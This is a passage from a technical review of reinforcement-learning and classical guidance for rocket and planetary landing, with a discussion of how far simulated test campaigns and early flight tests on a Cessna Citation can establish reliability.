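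Once a landing problem is convex, a solver can find the global optimum in a bounded number of steps. But this guarantee applies to a model that treats the vehicle as a point mass, so a separate controller has to rotate the vehicle. According to *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* (2026), convex guidance has flown or been proposed for several planetary and lunar missions, but an exact convex version exists only for problems with a favourable structure. Problems that include aerodynamic forces or rotation usually lack that structure. Engineers can instead solve a series of convex approximations, as Mceowen and colleagues do for entry, but without the same guarantee.

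### Tuning a sliding law in 2013

Wibben and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune a classical law for landing on the Moon, without training a neural network to fly. Their sliding law drives the vehicle towards a state in which its velocity is

v = −Λ r / (t_F − t),

where t_F is the landing time and Λ is a gain. The remaining distance then shrinks in proportion to (t_F − t)^Λ. With Λ = 2, a quarter of the distance is left halfway through the remaining time. Any gain above one brings both distance and speed to zero at t_F.

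The law has five settings: a gain for each of the three axes, the landing time, and the time by which the vehicle should reach the sliding state. With two sets of values chosen from earlier work, a 1,900 kg lander used 36% and 16% more propellant than the optimum GPOPS computed for the same start. The learning algorithm then searched for settings that gave small landing errors and low propellant use over 144 starting states, with sensor noise. With the tuned settings, the lander used 3.2% more propellant than the optimum.

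The comparison isolates the effect of tuning because the law, the model and the sensors stayed the same. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was needed, since an ordinary search over five numbers might have done as well. The optimum was slightly unrealistic because GPOPS could throttle the engine down to 1.5 N, while the tuned law never went below about 4,000 N. The gap to a realistic optimum would be smaller. In 1,000 flights with varied starting states, navigation errors and engine flow, the misses were close to zero, but Wibben and colleagues report that some flights ended with significant leftover speed.

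Solari later combined a neural network with Apollo guidance for a simulated Mars landing, which improved accuracy, propellant use and training speed. The task became much harder when the lander also had to keep a camera pointed at the landing site and accept a new target on the way down. Solari found it hard to get acceptable propellant use and camera pointing at the same time. The simulator treated the lander as a point mass, and some commands implied rotation too fast for a real vehicle.

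### A six-degree-of-freedom Mars lander

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018) simulated a lander's rotation as well as its translation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*. Their network handled both guidance and control by directly setting the thrust of four engines, each between 1,000 and 5,000 N, on a 2,000 kg lander. Flights started at an altitude of about 2.3 km, anywhere within a 4 km² area, with the lander descending at 70 to 90 m/s.

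The team trained the network with PPO for 300,000 episodes. The reward favoured flying straight towards a point 15 m above the site at a steadily falling speed, then descending vertically. They had first tried several shaping rewards that were based on changes in progress and could not alter which policy is best, but none worked.

The 10,000 simulated test flights included variations of up to 5% in the lander's mass and random forces with a mean of up to 100 N and a standard deviation of 100 N. The standard deviation of the landing error was 0.7 m in each horizontal direction. The largest sideways error was 5.2 m, so at least one flight missed the 5 m requirement. Vertical speed at touchdown averaged 0.93 m/s and never exceeded 1.32 m/s; the limit on total speed was 2 m/s. The lander was never more than about 3.4° from level in pitch or 2.9° in roll.

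The network also landed from an area of 9 km² without retraining, and from 12 km² when flights began higher. Its inputs probably helped, since they included the difference between the actual and desired velocity but not the horizontal position. When the team moved the target 800 m in each horizontal direction partway down, the lander used about 30 kg more propellant on average and otherwise landed as well as before.

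The comparison with classical guidance covered only propellant. The network used 291 kg on average, 4% more than the 279 kg used by the energy-optimal law, which guided a point-mass lander that didn't have to rotate. For one starting state, the network used 290 kg and GPOPS 250 kg, a difference of 16%, though the paper reports 18%. A second network, trained for a point mass with the same reward, also used 290 kg. Rotation therefore explains almost none of the gap, and Gaudet and colleagues attribute it to the shaping reward. The reward favors slowing down steadily, while on the best path the lander might speed up first to save time.

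These results show that one network can do both jobs with a modest increase in propellant use. They don't establish whether it lands more accurately than a classical system, because the six-degree-of-freedom test didn't include a classical controller.

### Engine failure and a changing mass

In *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, Gaudet and Linares (2019) compared the landing accuracy of the energy-optimal guidance law, a network without memory and several recurrent networks. They tested each in 10,000 simulated landings with point-mass landers.

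In the engine-failure test, half the flights began with a fault that halved the available thrust along one horizontal axis and cut the vertical thrust by a third. Mass also varied by 10% and gravity by 5%. The number of steps in the table is how many steps back training traced the effects of the network's memory.

| Guidance | Mean miss | Worst miss | Mean touchdown speed | Worst touchdown speed | Mean propellant |
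|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-optimal law | 123 m | 1,061 m | 20.1 m/s | 59.3 m/s | 213 kg |
| Network without memory | 0.7 m | 1.8 m | 0.99 m/s | 4.67 m/s | 302 kg |
| Recurrent, 1 step | 0.9 m | 1.7 m | 0.95 m/s | 4.76 m/s | 298 kg |
| Recurrent, 20 steps | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.99 m/s | 1.15 m/s | 295 kg |
| Recurrent, 60 steps | 0.3 m | 1.1 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 295 kg |

The energy-optimal law used the least propellant because the lander often hit the ground before it had finished braking. Even after a fault, the engines could produce 16 kN of upward thrust, more than twice the lander's weight on Mars, so lack of power did not cause these failures. The law assumes unlimited thrust and could not detect a fault, while the networks had trained on thousands of flights with the same fault. That difference in preparation probably explains much of the gap. A fairer comparison would use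 guidance that detects the weak engine and replans within the reduced limits, which a convex optimiser can do.

Comparing the networks with each other is more informative, because they had the same inputs and training flights. Memory barely changed the average touchdown speed, but it cut the worst speed from 4.67 to 1.15 m/s. It helped only when training traced its effects over many steps, and the one-step recurrent network did no better than the network without memory.

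Worst cases can also change a lot between experiments. The same group repeated the engine-failure test in *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019). The 20-step network again had a worst touchdown speed of 1.15 m/s. The one-step network's worst miss rose from 1.7 m to 511 m, and it hit the ground at up to 43 m/s, although its average miss was still 0.9 m.

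In another test, Gaudet and Linares made the engine so inefficient that the lander burned about 1,200 of its 2,000 kg on the way down. The energy-optimal law missed by up to 19.6 m and landed at unsafe speeds. The 60-step network missed by at most 1.1 m, landed at no more than 1.21 m/s and used 10% less propellant. However, the energy-optimal law received only the initial mass. A flight computer can estimate the current mass by adding up the propellant it has commanded the engine to burn, so this test mostly shows the effect of leaving out a simple calculation. The energy-optimal law did have the advantage of receiving the true gravity, which the networks did not receive.

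Memory mattered less in landings on an asteroid with unknown gravity and rotation. The classical law missed the target by 1.9 m on average, but by 1,811 m in the worst flight. Every network, including the one without memory, landed within 2 m of the target. The recurrent networks' main advantage was lower propellant use, about 1.4 kg per landing compared with 1.6 kg.

In the last test, the networks had to land on Mars using only four radar altimeters, whose simulated readings were very inaccurate near the ground. With the beams kept on the target and a narrower range of starting states, the 20-step network landed 0.3 m from the target on average, at 1.6 m/s. Its largest miss was 116 m, and its highest touchdown speed was 65 m/s. The test did not include a classical system. A suitable one would combine a guidance law with a navigation filter that estimates position from the same radar.

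### Attention and recurrent networks on a returning rocket

Carradori and colleagues compared two kinds of memory on a much more detailed problem, the last 2 km of a rocket stage's return to Earth. Their simulator had six degrees of freedom, a centre of mass that moved as propellant burned, and wind with turbulence and gusts. Air density varied by up to 10% and the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 15%. The simulator also included navigation and engine errors. The policy controlled the thrust, the direction of the engine and four fins.

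One network used long short-term memory (LSTM), a common recurrent design. Its memory has a fixed size, so an early gust affects a command 20 seconds later only if information about the gust remains in memory after all the updates in between.

The other network used attention, which looks back at stored steps directly. It turns the current step into a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier step into a key and a value. It then computes

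softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into weights that add up to one. If two earlier steps score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is mostly the first step's value. The version in this study also had gates that make it easier to train by reinforcement learning.

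The classical baseline was an LQR that tracked a single minimum-propellant trajectory, computed without wind or other disturbances. A successful landing had to be within 10 m of the target, with a vertical speed below 2 m/s, a horizontal speed below 1.5 m/s, a tilt below 3° and rotation below 3° per second. Each controller flew 1,000 landings.

| Guidance | Mean miss | Mean horizontal speed | Mean vertical speed | Mean propellant | Within all limits except vertical speed | Within all limits |
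|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0 m | 0.23 m/s | 3.39 m/s | 536 kg | 1,000 | about 70 |
| LSTM | 0.8 m | 0.55 m/s | 3.92 m/s | 506 kg | 489 | not given |
| LQR | 6.9 m | 1.45 m/s | 0.53 m/s | 502 kg | 390 | 390 |

Carradori and colleagues conclude that the attention network clearly outperforms the LQR. It does on position, horizontal speed and rotation, but the LQR met the full list of limits more than five times as often. Touchdown speed is one of the main measures of a good landing, and the landing legs have to absorb nearly three times as much energy at 3.4 m/s as at 2 m/s.

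The high speed comes partly from the reward. When the researchers penalised vertical speed more heavily, the policy kept the rocket just above the site because it earned a bonus for being close. Wind then pushed the rocket off course, and the corrections worsened its attitude. The engine also leaves little margin for error. After burning 536 kg of propellant, the rocket weighs about 34 kN, less than the engine's minimum thrust of 40 kN, so it can't hover upright and starts to climb if it brakes too early.

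As a remedy, Carradori and colleagues propose a simple formula that takes over from the network in the last two or three metres and raises the thrust. They expect this to make every landing successful, but give no touchdown figures for it. It may not be enough for the fastest flights, which came down at up to about 5 m/s, because the thrust can change by only 10 kN per second. If the engine is at minimum thrust when the formula takes over at 3 m, a rocket falling at 5 m/s would still hit the ground at about 3 m/s. Starting higher would help, but would leave more of the landing to a classical law.

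The LQR had the same disadvantages seen in the entry comparisons. It had to return to a path planned for still air, and separate loops controlled the vehicle's position and rotation. The researchers tuned it extensively, first with linear analysis and then with dispersed flights. But the network trained with wind, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of a richer model. Comparing the network with a controller that replans its path during the descent would test this better.

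The two networks were trained in the same simulator with the same reward, so the difference between their results is better evidence about the effect of memory. The attention network kept all 1,000 flights within the limits other than vertical speed, compared with 489 for the LSTM, and trained in about half the time. The LSTM landed slightly closer to the target on average, but its rotation and tilt varied far more. These results don't establish a general ranking, because the comparison appears to use only one trained network of each kind, and the recurrent networks of Gaudet and Linares did well on simpler landings. The attention network also had access to its previous 250 commands and rewards. If the simulator calculated those rewards from the true state, they would have given the network information free of sensor noise, which a real rocket would not have.

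### Newer work, and the missing comparison with convex optimisation

Nehma, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *DreamLander*, train a model to predict how a lunar lander's observations will change, then train the policy partly on flights generated with that model. This usually takes fewer flights in the simulator than PPO. The lander moves in six degrees of freedom and receives a height map of the ground from a laser-like sensor, velocity measurements, and signals from contact sensors on its legs. They report landings within 2 m of the target at less than 0.3 m/s.

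Nehma and colleagues describe this as more accurate than the Apollo landings. Those were real flights with astronauts on board, so we can learn little from the comparison about how learned guidance performs against classical guidance. The simulated lander is also easier to fly than a real one in some ways. Its mass stays at 15,000 kg however much propellant it burns, and its main engine can throttle down to zero.

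Other recent work focuses on the order in which a policy learns its task. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) divides rocket landing into a distant approach, a soft descent near the pad and a complete landing. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026) uses a similar sequence and mixes earlier tasks into later training. This could make a difficult landing easier to learn, but that would not show that the finished policy beats classical guidance.

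The second of these papers credits Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro with showing that reinforcement learning can be at least as accurate as convex optimisation while running several orders of magnitude faster. Neither their 2018 study nor the January 2019 study by Gaudet and Linares makes this comparison. The closest comparison is with the 2018 study's single GPOPS trajectory, which used less propellant than the network. The 2025 rocket study didn't test convex optimisation either.

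The networks' speed advantage is also shrinking. The 2018 network needed less than a millisecond per command, and the attention network needed about 6 milliseconds on a laptop processor. *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization via Exact Condensation and Strong Convex Regularization* (2026) describes a convex method designed to solve a landing problem in microseconds. This method handles only the motion of a point mass, whereas some networks also control rotation, but computing time alone is no longer a strong reason to prefer a network.

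For a point mass in a vacuum with known thrust limits, a learned policy can at best match convex optimisation on propellant use, because the solver finds the global optimum. A network could do better where the solver's model is wrong, for example in gusty wind or after an undetected engine fault. A useful trial would therefore test both methods in a simulator like the one in the 2025 study, with the optimiser recomputing its solution every second or so and an ordinary attitude controller following its commands.

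### Landing compared with entry

Landing is in some ways an easier test than entry. It is shorter, so model errors have less time to build up. No optimal rocket landing in the 2025 study lasts more than 35 seconds, while a winged vehicle's entry takes about 25 minutes. An uncorrected, unmodelled acceleration of 0.1 m/s² moves a vehicle 61 m in 35 seconds, but more than 110 km in 25 minutes. The forces during landing are also simpler, especially on the Moon, where there is no air. The engine acts directly on the vehicle's speed, while an entry vehicle can change its speed only by changing its path.

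Errors are harder to recover from at the end of a landing than at the end of entry. A capsule that finishes entry a few kilometres off target can still open its parachute, and a winged vehicle can correct some of its error in the final glide. A lander has no later phase in which to correct a mistake, and one that can't hover has almost no chance to try again. Steering can also get harder as a rocket slows, because the force on its fins falls with the square of its airspeed. In still air, that force is roughly a thousand times weaker at 3 m/s than at 100 m/s.

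The simulated flights in the 2018 study ended when the lander's altitude reached zero, so they couldn't show whether it would bounce, slide or fall over. This matters because several recent commercial landers tipped over or landed with little margin, as *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* notes. DreamLander's simulator does model contact between the legs and the terrain.

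Propellant sloshing is another difficulty. Liquid propellant made up almost a third of the rocket's starting mass in the 2025 study, and when the vehicle tilts, it can slosh and keep pushing on the tank walls after the tilt has stopped. Carradori and colleagues modeled the rocket as rigid and left out sloshing, although they discouraged fast rotation partly to limit it. A policy that makes many quick corrections could look steady in that simulator but make the propellant slosh in a real tank.

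## What simulated trials can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence for learned entry and landing guidance is a count of failures in simulated flights. Such a count puts an upper bound on a policy's failure rate in one simulator, under dispersions the testers chose. Running more flights tightens that bound, but it doesn't make the simulator more like the real atmosphere or vehicle.

### What a count of flights proves

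Gaudet and colleagues' recurrent entry policy flew 5,000 simulated entries under its training conditions without a failure, but its true failure rate may still be above zero. If each flight fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 5,000 flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 0.06%, or about one in 1,700 flights.

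When some simulated flights fail, the results give both a lower and an upper limit on the underlying failure rate, such as 0.35% and 1.6% for the entry policy trained by inverse reinforcement learning. On ReFEx, the network failed in 13 of 500 flights, which gives a range of about 1.4% to 4.4%, and DLR's own guidance failed in 11, which gives 1.1% to 3.9%. Halving the width of these ranges would take about four times as many flights.

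A measured success rate just above a requirement is weak evidence that the policy meets it. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) required a 95% chance of a safe landing in a simple two-dimensional simulator. It treated every success rate as equally likely at first, then updated the probabilities over up to 100 test landings. One controller landed safely 95.7% of the time, but the probability that its true rate was at least 95% was only 0.57. For a controller that landed safely 99% of the time, that probability was 0.96. With the same starting assumption, a controller would need 58 safe landings in a row to reach a probability of 0.95.

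Launch vehicle engineers already account for sampling uncertainty in their requirements. In *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, Hanson and Beard explain that a vehicle typically has to meet a requirement in a stated share of cases, with at most a 10% risk that the campaign passes a vehicle that should fail. For their example share of 99.865%, a campaign needs 1,705 simulated flights if none fail. A campaign of 5,000 can include up to three failures and still pass.

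### One failure in a billion hours

Passenger aircraft must meet a much stricter target. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, limits catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analyzed an even stricter case of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies of the system running side by side.

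A fast simulator could greatly shorten a test of three billion hours, which is 7.2 billion entries of 25 minutes each. Van Mierlo's 100 million random flights took about 4,000 processor-hours. At that rate, 1,000 processors would complete 7.2 billion entries in about 12 days. Butler and Finelli accept that a system could in theory be tested to such a level if it rarely needs a new output and testers can run it much faster than real time. They rule this out for flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Entry guidance that issues a command every two seconds comes closer to meeting their conditions.

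But van Mierlo's simulator had three degrees of freedom and no wind. DLR's detailed simulator takes 20 minutes to simulate one ReFEx flight, so 7.2 billion flights would take 2.4 billion processor-hours. Running that many flights is practical only in a simulator that leaves out much of what could go wrong.

Entry vehicles usually have a looser reliability requirement than airliners. A 99.865% requirement allows about one failure in 740 flights, which a modest number of simulated flights can check. For these vehicles, the accuracy of the simulator is a bigger problem than the number of simulated flights.

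### More flights in the wrong simulator

Hanson and Beard warn that if engineers model the system or its uncertainties incorrectly, they are "just playing with incorrect statistics". Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator leaves out an effect that would make a policy fail in one real flight out of ten. That possibility alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of failure on the next real flight. This is more than the 0.06% limit from 5,000 simulated flights without a failure, and no number of further flights in the same simulator would reduce it.

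Gaudet and colleagues point out that heating in hypersonic flight bends the airframe and wears away its surface, so the aerodynamics change during the flight in ways that depend on the path. Calculating the airflow accurately takes too much computing for training or large test campaigns, so they expect the model used for both to differ substantially from real flight. Their 3% variation in lift, drag and density stands in for these effects, but the figure is a guess, and each error stays constant through a flight instead of growing as the vehicle heats up.

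Testing a policy on new simulated flights shows whether it has merely learned the flights in its training set, but doesn't reveal errors in the simulator. If the simulator overstates lift at high speed, it does so in both training and testing, so the policy is not penalized for relying on lift that the real vehicle won't have. A second simulator helps only where it differs from the first, and two simulators that use the same aerodynamic tables share every error in those tables.

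Even a correct list of dispersions can give a misleading failure rate. Hanson and Beard separate quantities that change from flight to flight, such as wind, from quantities that are fixed but not yet known, such as an aerodynamic coefficient. Suppose a policy never fails over 90% of a coefficient's possible range and fails half the time over the rest. A simulation campaign that draws a new value for every flight will show a 5% failure rate. The real vehicle has only one value, so its failure rate is either zero or 50%.

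For NASA's Ares I rocket, engineers defined several fixed vehicles, including a heavy, slow one and a light, fast one, and ran a separate campaign for each. Gaudet and colleagues drew new aerodynamic errors for every flight. This is sensible in training, because the policy has to cope with whichever vehicle engineers build, but testing would be more informative if it also included a campaign at each extreme.

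### Flying outside the training range

Testers can partly check for such errors by simulating worse conditions than those used in training. Gaudet and colleagues did this, running 5,000 flights per condition. All the tests below include the weakened actuators and varied starting states used in training.

| Condition | Success | Mean miss | Worst miss | Worst altitude error | Mean speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
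| As in training (3% errors in lift, drag and density) | 100% | 47 m | 135 m | 585 m | 44 m/s |
| Mass and wing area also varied by 10% | 100% | 53 m | 164 m | 556 m | 44 m/s |
| 1% sensor errors added | 99.98% | 48 m | 1,178 m | 589 m | 42 m/s |
| 5% errors in lift, drag and density | 99.98% | 50 m | 1,047 m | 747 m | 46 m/s |
| 10% errors in lift, drag and density | 99.90% | 74 m | 3,891 m | 6,658 m | 352 m/s |

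The policy's performance degrades gradually. With 5% errors, and with sensor errors, only one flight failed, and it exceeded the 1 km limit by less than 200 m. The largest miss grew much sooner than the mean miss. Going from 3% to 5% errors added more than 900 m to the largest miss and 3 m to the mean.

The success rate is the least informative column. No trials failed at 3% and five failed at 10%, but if the true failure rates were equal, all five failures would fall in the 10% set by chance one time in 32. The mean speed error, which didn't count towards success, rose eightfold, and this is far stronger evidence of a decline in performance.

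The effect of a modelling error also depends on which quantity is wrong. Changing the mass or the wing area scales the accelerations from lift and drag by the same factor, so the lift-to-drag ratio stays the same. But if lift is 10% lower than modelled and drag is 10% higher, the ratio falls by 18%, which shortens the glide under any guidance. Some of the five failures may therefore have been unavoidable. Running an optimiser on those five cases would show whether a successful path existed.

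### Searching for failures

Random sampling spends nearly all of its flights on conditions that the policy handles easily. Importance sampling instead draws the dispersions from a distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for the bias. If p is the realistic distribution, the estimated failure probability is

P ≈ (1/N) Σ fᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the set of dispersions in flight i, and fᵢ is 1 if that flight fails and 0 otherwise.

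Suppose a policy fails only when the air is more than 4.5 standard deviations denser than expected. If density is normally distributed, this happens about 3.4 times in a million. If the tester centres the sampling on 4.5 standard deviations, half of the simulated flights fail, and each failure is weighted to correct for the oversampling of dense air. A failure right at the threshold has a weight of about 1/25,000. A thousand flights then give the failure probability to within about 7%, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 58 million flights for the same accuracy.

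The risk is that q misses one of the ways the policy can fail. If the same policy also failed in unusually thin air, those 1,000 flights would almost certainly not include such a failure, and the estimate would look precise but be too low. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) recommends choosing q with the cross-entropy method, which adapts the sampling distribution over several rounds. A common version simulates a batch of flights, fits a new distribution to those that came closest to failing, and repeats. Choosing q gets harder as the number of uncertain quantities grows. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) addresses this by looking for a few combinations of quantities that matter most. Its tests include a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

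Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that controls the disturbances facing the guidance system under test. The agent gains reward for causing a failure or coming close, and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. The method needs no access to the guidance system's internals, so it should suit a recurrent policy whose failures depend on a history of gusts and sensor errors.

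*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used a search for failures to test a prototype of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The search varied how the pilots flew in 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, and it found near mid-air collisions (passes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling with the same computing time found none.

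The search was trying to cause collisions from starting positions that already made one likely, so the 18% isn't a failure rate. The search gave the developers a set of causes. In some encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the warning. In a few three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting instructions and none could get out of the way. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

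They also ran the search on two systems at once, looking for encounters in which only one failed. Across 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. The same method could compare a network with classical guidance on entry flights and find the conditions in which the network fails but the classical law does not, which can't be identified by comparing two success rates.

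Some searches ignore how likely each disturbance is and look for the worst one within fixed bounds, for example by training a second network to choose gusts that make the vehicle crash. This makes sense when engineers don't trust the probabilities. However, Lee and colleagues note that in many settings a sufficiently hostile environment can almost always cause a failure, so the search may produce a sequence of gusts that would never occur in a real atmosphere. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that cause them. Engineers can retrain the policy on the failures they find, but they must then search again because the new policy may fail under other conditions.

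### Which training run gets tested

Training involves chance, so repeating it with a different random seed produces a different policy. Policy quality can also vary widely within a single run. Jiang and Yang saved a landing controller after every million simulator steps. The versions saved at 7, 8, 9 and 10 million steps landed safely 94.1%, 87.2%, 88.9% and 95.7% of the time. Each was tested on about 100 landings, so chance could explain some of that variation, but it would be risky to assume that more training always helps. Reward was not a reliable guide to safety either, since some high-reward flights ended in unsafe touchdowns.

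Reporting only the best result makes a method look better than it is. If ten trained networks all have a true success rate of 95% and each flies 100 test flights, there is about a 72% chance that the best of them will score 98% or more. This bias is easy to avoid by testing the chosen network on new flights and reporting only those results, as Cadamuro's 400 later ReFEx flights allow.

Simulated flights of one trained network don't show how well the next one will perform, which matters if a late change to the vehicle requires retraining. Gaudet and colleagues report a single trained entry policy. Fabisch and colleagues trained each design ten times, which is a better basis for judging a method, particularly when researchers publish the worst run as well as the median. Worst cases can differ greatly, as they did between the two engine-failure experiments by Gaudet and Linares.

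### Exploiting the simulator or the reward

Training tries hundreds of thousands of flights and keeps whatever raises the reward, so if a simulator error makes some maneuver look too good, the policy is likely to learn that maneuver. This happened with the ReFEx network trained without a penalty on jitter, which did slightly better than the smoother network in the simple simulator and clearly worse in the detailed one. More test flights in the simple simulator would only have increased confidence in the wrong network.

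A policy can also exploit the reward even when the simulator is perfectly accurate. Carradori and colleagues' rocket policy, for example, stayed just above the landing site to keep earning a bonus. Testers can catch this in the training simulator if they measure the outcome they want, such as a completed landing at a safe speed. They need a different simulator or a real flight to catch a policy that exploits errors in the simulator.

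A classical optimiser also exploits whatever its model allows. Palmer and Rao's, for example, produced a trajectory right along the heating limit. In that case, though, engineers could see why the trajectory failed and add a margin in the right place.

### Classical guidance also relies on Monte Carlo campaigns

Defenders of learned guidance can fairly point out that classical guidance has the same limitation. Five thousand simulated flights can't establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate for a predictor-corrector any more than for a network, and nobody has flown Apollo's law or FNPEG for 3 billion hours. Engineers accept classical guidance largely on the basis of a few thousand simulated flights, with the same guessed dispersions and often the same simulator that they used for tuning.

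A classical control law derived from a model may not perform as designed either, and simulated trials can help expose and fix the problem. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) describes a model-based controller for powered descent that was designed to break its limits in at most 5% of flights. It broke them in 9.6% of 1,000 simulated flights because the design relied on a simplified model. Redesigning it in stages with 600 simulated cases reduced the rate to 3.1%.

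Engineers can analyse the structure of a classical control law, which gives them evidence beyond the simulated trials. An engineer can read Apollo's guidance law, predict that it will lose accuracy when the real sensitivities differ from the stored ones, and test exactly those cases. For an attitude controller with scheduled gains, stability analysis shows how much delay or extra control response it can tolerate at each flight condition. This analysis depends on a model and holds only near the conditions analysed, but it can reveal a weakness that 5,000 sampled flights missed. A trained network has no terms with a known physical meaning, so engineers have less information for deciding where to look for weaknesses.

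The structure of a classical guidance law also helps engineers after a failure. If a predictor-corrector misses because it ignores the planet's rotation, they can add the missing term and explain why the rest of the law should behave as before. They would still rerun the simulations, but with a reason to expect improvement. Retraining a network can change its commands in every situation, so earlier successes are much weaker evidence about the new version. Even for conventional software, Butler and Finelli found that a steady record of repairs isn't enough to show extreme reliability. Extrapolating from one program's first six bug fixes, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years of testing.

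The advantage of being easier to analyse is smaller for some modern classical methods. An onboard optimiser may solve a problem with thousands of variables, and engineers can't easily predict when it will fail to converge. A network limited to small corrections on top of a classical law may be easier to analyse than such an optimiser. Classical guidance also has a flight record, and engineers could compare predicted and actual flights for Curiosity and Orion. A learned entry policy that has flown only in simulation has no such check on its simulator.

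## Flight tests of learned and adaptive controllers

Flight tests can expose errors in the simulator used to train a controller. But most flight tests of learned controllers have used vehicles far slower than those in the entry studies, and few have included a classical controller for comparison.

In flights by DLR and Delft University of Technology in November 2022 and August 2023, a controller based on reinforcement learning moved the control surfaces of a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet. This is one of the best-documented cases. The journal version of *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 trials, five of which failed.

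Unlike an entry policy, the Citation controller worked in the inner loop, moving the elevator, ailerons and rudder to produce a commanded pitch or roll rate. It also had no training before takeoff. The team reset it after every trial, so each time it had to learn from scratch how the aircraft responded.

### Learning a control law in flight

The longer conference version of *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP), as three linked calculations.

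1. Identify a local model. Let x be the measured state, such as pitch rate and angle of attack, together with the commanded rate. Let u be the position of the control surface, and let Δ mean the change from one step to the next. Over a short step, Δx_{t+1} ≈ F Δx_t + G Δu_t. The matrix F describes how the present motion carries on, and G describes how strongly, and in which direction, the surface changes it. The computer updates both 1,000 times a second, giving older measurements less weight.
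2. Estimate the cost to go, which is the discounted sum of all future costs. The cost of one step is c = eᵀQe + uᵀRu, where e is the error in the rate and Q and R are weights chosen by the designer. The method assumes that the cost to go has the form V(x) = xᵀPx, and fits P to recent flight data so that V(x_t) = c_t + βV(x_{t+1}).
3. Improve the control law by choosing the surface movement that minimises the estimated cost: Δu_t = −(R + βGᵀPG)⁻¹ [R u_{t−1} + βGᵀP x_t + βGᵀPF Δx_t].

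The iADP controller has no neural network and is closer to an LQR, which also has weights Q and R and a matrix P. LQR designers calculate P before the flight from a model of the vehicle, while iADP fits it to measurements during the flight.

The controller also optimizes over only a short horizon. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a nominal discount factor of β = 0.4, so a cost five steps away counts for about 1% of its value. This makes the controller less sensitive to errors in the local model, but it also means the flights provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can plan a long trajectory.

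The team chose iADP partly because it needs little data and has few parameters, which engineers can interpret. Researchers at Delft had already tested a related method, which used small neural networks, in simulations of the same aircraft. Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen (2020), in *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft*, warned that unstable learning could cause unacceptable failures in a real system, and added a slowly changing copy of the critic to stabilize it.

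### 36 trials on the Citation

Each trial began with 20 to 25 seconds in which the computer moved the control surfaces in a preset pattern and estimated F and G, which made up its model. The first ten trials used sequential learning, in which the controller fixed the model after this phase, spent up to 40 seconds learning P, fixed P, and then had to follow a series of commanded rates. The remaining trials used continuous learning, in which the controller kept updating the model and the control law during flight.

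Konatala, Müller and colleagues add a third campaign, from December 2023, with 15 more trials.

| Learning | Axis | Campaign | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Pitch | 2022 and August 2023 | 7 | 2 |
| Sequential | Roll | 2022 and August 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous | Pitch | August 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| Continuous | Roll | August 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| Continuous, flaps and gear fixed during the trial | Roll | December 2023 | 9 | 0 |
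| Continuous, flaps or gear moved during the trial | Roll | December 2023 | 6 | 2 |

All 11 trials with continuous learning in August 2023 met the specification. If the five failures had fallen at random among the first 21 trials, all five would have come in the first ten only about one time in 80. So the improvement is probably real, but continuous learning may not explain all of it, because the team was also fixing other problems. Eleven successes in 11 trials are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence.

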